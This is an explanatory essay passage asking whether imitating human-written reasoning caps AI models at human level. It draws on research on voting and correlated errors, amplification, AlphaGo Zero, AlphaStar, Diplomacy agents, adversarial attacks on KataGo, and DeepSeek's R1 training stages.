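The most direct reply comes from *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), which argues that human performance isn't an upper bound, even for models trained mainly to imitate human writing. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read, so it has more information to combine. Developers also often add reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful answers without requiring anyone to demonstrate them. As evidence, the paper cites next-word prediction, at which models already appeared to be much better than people, and simple tasks that people had taught models to do more accurately than people could themselves.

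The first of these reasons challenges premise 1 directly, because wide reading is still imitation. The second challenges only the idea that developers must leave the examples out. A critic who relies on it accepts that reward adds something that examples lack, and so can agree with DeepSeek about the value of reinforcement learning and still reject the narrow claim.

The theory paper *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes one such mixed route. It agrees with Silver and Sutton that human training data constrains current models, but suggests that a language model could eventually discover superhuman behaviour by proposing solutions and refining them with feedback, for example from a proof checker. On this view, the base model's human knowledge helps it explore, because a model that can already write a valid program, even a useless one, doesn't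 have to search through random strings of characters. If this route leads to superintelligence, the broad claim is false. The narrow claim could still be true, because the route requires pretraining but not necessarily fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Google DeepMind, Silver's former employer, has published a broader view. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) sets out four pathways to superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI as capable as people across the board: scaling up models and data, shifts to new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Self-evolution could contribute to any of them. But coordination, for instance, could in principle make a superhuman group out of members that each learned from human examples, much as a research institute can solve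 problems that none of its scientists could solve alone.

Recursive self-improvement is also close to the plan that WIRED attributes to most AI companies, which is to use the coding and research abilities of language models to build superintelligence. The plan's success would refute the narrow claim if the models built a superintelligence that still learned to reason from human solutions. If they instead built one that learned entirely from experience, superintelligence would still have come through self-evolution, and Silver would have been wrong only about who had to invent such a system.

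Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects superintelligence as a goal. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says that it does harm when it dominates public discussion. He prefers to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon. His objection calls into question premise 4, which assumes that superintelligence needs a definite set of fields, but it doesn't favour either training method.

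## Does imitating people cap a model at human level?

A perfect predictor of human text, sampled normally, produces what people would write. This is the simplest argument for premise 1, the claim that a model trained to reason by imitating people cannot get far beyond them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this argument and then looked for ways around it.

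### The cap as a theorem

In their setting, k experts supply the training data. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i produces the output y with probability fᵢ(y | x). Every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. A learner with unlimited data ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

A reward measures how good each output is. Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards too:

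R(f) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts gets their average score, so it can't beat the best of them. If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of questions right, the model gets 60%. This limit is stricter than the one DeepSeek claims human examples impose, because a perfect imitator only matches its average source.

The proof assumes that the model draws its outputs at random from the probabilities it learned, that all the experts contribute equally on every subject, that they work from the same information as the model, and that they do not improve. Each of the main ways to exceed the cap removes one of these assumptions.

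### Averaging out errors

Suppose 11 people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹¹⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.753

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 11. The group is right about 75% of the time, although none of its members does better than 60%.

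A language model can produce the majority's answer without anyone counting votes. If it has learned from all 11 people, it assigns the highest probability to the answer most of them gave. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities and is right 60% of the time, as the theorem predicts. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer, and its accuracy rises to 75%.

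Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with 50 million parameters, to predict written records of chess games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The records included moves and results but no board positions, rules or player ratings. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500 against the chess program Stockfish, well above anyone in their training data. The advantage disappeared at normal temperature.

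Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the 1000 model raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the theory, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

The 1500 model did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to measure, so a vote had fewer mistakes to cancel. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000-rated one. This matters for superintelligence because the effect disappeared at an ordinary amateur level, far below the best human players. They also warn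 that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert.

Voting can lower accuracy when people share a misconception. If each of the 11 has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority a 25% chance. Correlated errors also limit what larger groups can achieve. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, the random variation in the vote never shrinks to zero, however many voters there are. The limit on accuracy can be calculated with a formula in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which assumes that part of each solver's performance depends on a shared factor. If each solver is right 60% of the time, even an unlimited number would reach only the following accuracy.

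| Correlation between solvers | Accuracy of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 60% |

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

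Choosing models for their differences makes their majority votes a little less likely to be wrong. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On that test the groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, because they more often failed to reach a majority. These votes were among models, not among the people who wrote their training data. But people also share misconceptions, and most experts may well be wrong in the same way about an unsolved scientific problem.

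### Combining what different people know

People write more about what they know. This violates the theorem's assumption that all experts contribute equally on every subject, and it means a model can outperform its sources even without a lower sampling temperature.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote half of the text in each field, a model that imitated the text perfectly would also score 60%. But if each field's specialist wrote 80% of its text, the model would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which is higher than either person's score.

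Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a network of made-up facts. Each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. When there were enough experts, and they wrote mainly about what they knew, a small model trained on their writing answered almost every question correctly. This effect, which the researchers call skill selection, can give a model broader knowledge than any human, but on each question the model does no better than the best-informed author.

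A model can combine facts from different people to produce answers that none of them knew. One expert might know which town an inventor came from, and another which country that town is in, without either knowing the inventor's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on such separate facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. They then tested it on two-step questions that no single expert could answer. It got 34% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

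This is direct evidence against a strict cap, since the model learned only by imitation and answered questions that none of its sources could. But each answer only required combining two known facts in a way the model had already seen in other examples. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, which a superintelligence would need for problems that existing methods can't solve.

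### Predicting can be harder than writing

The theorem also assumes that the experts worked from the same information as the model. Authors often know something that the text so far doesn't reveal, and predicting their next words can then take more ability than writing them did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023).

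One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer might choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. For large primes, factoring is much harder than multiplying. Similarly, scientists report what their experiment showed, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

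The example also shows an ambiguity in the simple argument for a cap. A perfect predictor would write what people write, but people could write this page only because they already knew the factors. If a user typed in a new product in the same format, the predictor would factor it, even at normal temperature.

Yudkowsky's argument shows what would reduce a model's prediction errors, but not whether training will ever get a model that far. He grants that GPT models won't factor large numbers this way. Several commenters on the post made the related objection that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a system with limited computing power will achieve.

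Even if a model acquires such a skill, it may never appear in the model's output. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play the person's mistakes correctly. She is less error-prone than the character, but her audience sees only the character's mistakes. Similarly, if a prompt looks like a struggling student's homework, the most accurate prediction of the next text contains the student's errors, however much mathematics the model knows. A developer has to find a prompt or further training that makes the model use its full ability.

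Experiments confirm that a model can predict text better than people but write worse. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at guessing the next token of ordinary web text than even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019 that wrote far less coherently than a competent person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a model can be better than people at this task and still plan badly, and that its advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge. Superhuman prediction is therefore only weak evidence, so far, of superhuman reasoning.

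### Imitating a person with helpers

The theorem assumes that the experts never improve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants. As the model improves, so do the assisted person's answers, which the model then learns to imitate.

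1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The program trains the model to give that answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model as an assistant.

At first the model's answers are random, so it learns only from what the person can do alone. Once it can handle easy questions, the person can delegate those to it and answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a separate model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. If everything works, the final model approximates the output of a very large team of copies of the person.

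Iterated amplification isn't self-evolution, because the only standard for the quality of answers is the person's choices, not an outside reward. A superintelligence produced this way would refute the narrow claim, since it would have learned from records of how a person reasons through problems.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A model trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and every task was easy for a program to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether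 people can divide up interesting real-world problems.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky makes the main objection to this method. He imagines a system of agents who each work for one day, starting out with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. None of them would have time to understand the problem. They might carry out the steps of a larger program that did understand it, but then the intelligence would come from that program, and someone would have to explain where the program came from.

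Christiano replied that they disagree about how far thinking can be divided up, and that experiments should settle it. He also conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. A person with thousands of years to work on a problem would be far more capable than any living expert, so a cap at that level would still allow superintelligence in many fields. But we lack evidence that amplification can get anywhere near that level.

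### Four pathways beyond human level

A group of human-level systems might also surpass people, though Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a single intellect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies in *From AGI to ASI*, a longer Google DeepMind study of the four pathways to superintelligence. Their standard of performance is also higher than Bostrom's, because a superintelligence must reliably outdo tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so about ten times faster.

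| Pathway | How it could surpass people | Does it need self-evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models trained on more data, or many more copies running faster | Extra copies don't need it; larger models may need data from their own attempts |
| New paradigms | A different architecture or training method, such as pretraining by reinforcement learning | It depends on the method |
| Coordination of agents | Human-level systems that divide up work as a company or research institute does | No |
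| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems that design better AI, produce better training data or organise research more efficiently | Better data may involve it; better designs and organisation need not |

Scaling comes closest to continuing current practice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 11.25. Human writing can't grow nearly that fast, and the researchers cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out this decade. They expect that moving from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably require going beyond the limits of human data.

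Self-evolution is one source of new data. A model can spend extra computation searching for better answers than it would normally give, then train on them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved this way. Simulations and conversations with users are other sources. Developers can add any of these to the human examples.

Coordinating many copies of one model requires no new training. A million copies can work through a large project quickly, but they are likely to share the same blind spots and so make the same errors. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and they consider it an open question whether near-identical agents can become much smarter as a group.

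The main difficulty with recursive self-improvement is judging the results. According to the study, improvement may stall if developers can't evaluate systems that are better than they are. This problem would affect self-evolution as much as any other form of self-improvement.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how far each pathway will go, but if any version reached superintelligence without self-evolution, it would refute the unstated premise that self-evolution is the only route.

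### How strong a cap survives

The most serious remaining argument for a cap is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues discuss and credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Under this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human ideas but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and they think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity.

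They are probably right about that model, but no person who had read only the same books would arrive at general relativity either. Like Silver and Sutton's example of a system trained on the science of 300 years ago, this supports testing ideas against the world more than it supports leaving human reasoning out of the training. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier kept a single model near human level, a large group of models might still far exceed that level.

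Premise 1 is therefore false as a strict limit, because imitative models have outplayed all the players they learned from and answered questions that none of their sources could. A weaker version is still plausible, because a model that selected the best available knowledge in every field would be extraordinarily broad but only about as good as the leading expert in each. Superintelligence has to be far better than those experts, and none of these experiments took a purely imitative model that far, except at next-token prediction. The new theorems that language models have found don't show that imitation alone can do it, since the leading models also train by reinforcement learning. The evidence so far gives reason to doubt that imitation alone is enough, but it doesn't prove that imitation can't get there.

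## What games show about learning without human examples

The main precedent for the argument is Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, after learning from human games and then from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself and became far stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give a cautious version of premise 1 as one reason for leaving out human games, that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it.

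### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network, which starts with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how play might continue.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
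3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The program trains the network to give high probabilities to the moves that the search favoured, and to predict the winner from each position.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

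Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average predicted result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the probability the network gives it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Early on, the search mostly tries moves to which the network gives high probability. If one of these moves keeps leading to bad positions, its Q falls and the search tries other moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path.

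Training then adjusts the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the game's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of simulations that tried each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) The second term is the objective of supervised fine-tuning, with the search in place of a human author. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays much better than the network does alone. On the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final program scored 5,185 with search and its network scored 3,055 without it.

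### Did human games hold AlphaGo back?

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat another version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

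Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from an online Go server. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training, and its network made smaller errors when predicting the winners of professional games.

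This comparison supports the claim that imitation alone isn't enough, although the human games came from amateurs, and better games might have produced a stronger player. It doesn't test premise 2, that human examples restrict later learning, because the network trained on human games had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

AlphaGo Master comes closer to a test of premise 2. It used the same network design, search and reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started by learning from human games. Master lost heavily to Zero, as premise 2 would predict. However, Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the human games. The human games clearly didn't keep Master near human level, since no professional won a game against it.

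Move 37, the best-known example of machine creativity in Go, also came from a program that had first learned from human games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this move, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which defied centuries of conventional wisdom, as evidence that reward can lead to new ideas instead of more efficient versions of old ones. The move is good evidence for premise 3, that reward leads to strategies people didn't supply. But because of AlphaGo's human training, it is also evidence against a strong form of premise 2.

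Without human games to learn from, AlphaGo Zero developed differently from human players. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that no one had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn. People still supplied the rules and a scoring system, designed the network to suit a square grid, and built in the assumption that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

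AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi in 2018. All three games are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in such games, a suitable self-play algorithm converges to a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average against any opponent. The algorithm needs no human data, only enough computation and memory.

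### StarCraft: human games as a guide to exploration

The amount of computation required can be a serious obstacle to learning without human examples. In the video game StarCraft II, players build armies and command hundreds of units in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) count about 10²⁶ possible choices at each of a game's thousands of steps. Their program, AlphaStar, reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, but it relied on human games in three ways.

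It first learned to imitate recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it when its choices diverged from those of the imitating network. In part of its training, it was also rewarded for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings.

The researchers measured the contribution of each in smaller experiments, which gave the following Elo ratings.

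| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| A program that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's own "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's own "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for diverging from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

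Without human data, the program couldn't match the weakest built-in opponent. Learning from human games before reinforcement learning wasn't enough either, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human play throughout training.

Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain why human games help. If a program that has learned to fight well with ground units tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so the reward pushes it back to ground units. To find out that aircraft are worth using, it would have to build them and fly them skilfully over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Human games show that the strategy exists and roughly how to carry it out.

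In StarCraft, human patterns made useful exploration possible, whereas DeepSeek hypothesizes that they limit it. The experiments show that human data greatly reduced the computation needed. They used one map, one pairing of the game's three factions and a fixed amount of training, so they don't show that a longer run without human data would have failed. AlphaStar's results also don't support the idea that learning from human examples caps a system near the level of those examples. The version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players, and reinforcement learning then improved it much further.

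A program can sometimes learn a game without human data even when it has a huge number of choices. In Diplomacy, a board game of conquest, players give orders to all their units at once, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA with no human data and no hand-designed intermediate rewards. Since random orders are almost always useless, DORA explores by taking combinations that already look good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

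### Diplomacy: when the other players are people

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They have to cooperate to do well, because one player's units can support another's attack. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in this version with programs that had learned from human games. One such program did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also underperformed when it played with six of the human-trained programs. The two kinds of program had learned incompatible ways of playing, each of which worked well with others that played the same way.

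More computation wouldn't solve this problem. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues note that a cooperative game may allow many conventions, and people use only a few of them. Their clearest example is language. Programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. Starting from human play wasn't enough either, because further self-play still led the program away from human conventions.

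Their solution was to keep a human reference throughout, with the objective

expected reward − λ × (divergence from human play)

where the divergence measures how far the program's move probabilities are from those of a network trained to imitate people. This resembles GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, except that the reference imitates people and never changes. A large λ produces human-like play, and a small one produces play that pursues the reward more freely. The researchers drew λ from a range of values to model different kinds of player. They gave their own program, Diplodocus, a low λ, so it expected the others to play like people while it played more strategically itself.

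Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one version and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among players with more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so this is a serious problem for any plan to reach it by self-play alone. It is less of a problem for learning from experience in general, because a program could learn people's conventions by playing with them, and Silver and Sutton allow for experience of that kind. It also doesn't contradict the narrow claim, since Diplodocus imitated people's moves, not their written reasoning.

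### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

Even in Go, real programs fall short of the theoretical guarantee that self-play converges to a strategy no opponent can beat on average. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

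The first adversary that researchers trained against KataGo got it to pass too early when it played without search. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was then behind under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of these games, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

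They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones in turn. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. It typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until just before it loses the stones, often until the previous move.

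This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. With 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help.

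KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that showed the attack in progress. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost 94.1% of its games even when KataGo played without search. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was at fault. All three programs lost many games to newly trained adversaries.

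| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, hand-written positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, the same defence for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, the same defence for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
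| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI. The win rates don't cleanly rank the defences, because the researchers trained a different adversary for most rows. Still, the defences made attacks harder and countered each known attack using few resources, but they didn't remove the underlying weakness. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the encircled ring, with differences that barely matter to a human player. In one new attack, the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. It lost 91% of games this way at 512 simulations per move, already a superhuman setting, though more search helped.

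Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness in the Go programs. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose an error they share. To prevent this, AlphaStar's training included "exploiters", programs rewarded for finding weaknesses in the main ones. In the smaller experiments, adding exploiters raised the main programs' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But the Go experiments can't show whether self-play or deep learning in general caused the weakness, and they don't show that human games would have prevented it.

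Attacks on game-playing systems show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Proponents of self-evolution can reply that their claim is about ability, not reliability. That reply is less convincing for a superintelligence working in medicine or engineering, where a rare but total failure could outweigh many successes. The fixes so far have also relied on people, who noticed the attacks and wrote the first corrective positions by hand.

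### What Go has that reasoning in text lacks

AlphaGo Zero could practise without limit because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator. They give the exact consequence of every move, so the program could look ahead without error. A language model can predict what will happen if a company changes its prices or a chemist mixes two compounds, but it can't compute the result from fixed rules.

Go also gives an exact result. Every AlphaGo Zero game ended within 722 moves, and a simple calculation determined the winner. A proof checker comes close to this for mathematics, but most fields have no verifier as exact.

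The number of possible moves on each turn is also small. A Go player has at most 362 options, including passing, so there are at most about 47 million sequences of three moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, most of them nonsense, and a chain of thought may be thousands of tokens long.

Finally, self-play gives a model an opponent of equal strength. AlphaGo Zero won about half its games against itself both as a beginner and when it was superhuman, and reward is most informative at that success rate. A model training on a fixed set of questions moves away from that rate as it improves. Methods such as Absolute Zero try to recreate this advantage by having a model set its own problems.

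Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo Zero's method to text and failed. They prompted a model to mark each step of its reasoning, so that a tree search could treat the steps as moves. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial solution was. They ran the search on a set of questions, trained both networks on the answers it found, and repeated the process.

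Guo and colleagues give two reasons why training with tree search didn't lead to steady improvement. First, there were far too many possible continuations, so they limited how many the search could explore from each point, and it then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. Second, the value model was hard to train, for much the same reason that PPO's second network does poorly on half-written answers, and because it guided every step, its errors affected the whole search. They still found tree search useful for improving a finished model's answers when the value model was trained in advance, and they caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

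AlphaGo Zero used tree search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and it added random noise to the search so that any legal move may get a try. R1-Zero succeeded without tree search, but its training can only select among answers that the model has written unaided. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore only limited evidence that R1-Zero's method could go as far beyond human ability.

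## Do human-written examples restrict what a model can discover?

Premise 2 is that human-written examples narrow what a model can find in later training. To test this cleanly, developers would take two copies of a base model, fine-tune one on people's worked solutions, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare the results. The closest large-scale comparison is between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1, which both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

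### DeepSeek's two models, stage by stage

R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%.

DeepSeek made R1 in four stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives test scores for the model at the end of each one.

1. Dev1 is the base model after fine-tuning on thousands of cold-start examples.
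2. Dev2 is the result of reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. For Dev3, DeepSeek sampled answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on them together with other material, including writing and software engineering.
4. R1 is Dev3 after another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, the last 400 of which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
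|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics contest) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
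| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers its answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 is the base model trained on examples without reinforcement learning, not R1-Zero with examples added, so its low AIME score doesn't show that the examples did damage. The base model scored only 15.6%, so the examples greatly improved its performance. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's lower reasoning scores to the small cold-start set.

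Dev2 is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero, because both had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning questions. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, 5.1 lower on GPQA Diamond and 14.2 lower on CNMO, but its Codeforces rating was 243 points higher. The final model, R1, caught up with R1-Zero on AIME, leading by 1.9 points, or about half a problem out of 30. Its Codeforces rating was 585 points higher than R1-Zero's, but it still scored 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 lower on CNMO.

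Someone who accepts premise 2 can cite CNMO and GPQA Diamond, where models that had seen examples still scored below R1-Zero after two rounds of reinforcement learning, but a critic can cite Codeforces, where every such model beat R1-Zero. The mathematics results are the most puzzling, because AIME and CNMO both consist of hard contest problems for school students, and it's hard to see why examples would permanently restrict a model on one and not the other.

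### What else differed between the two models

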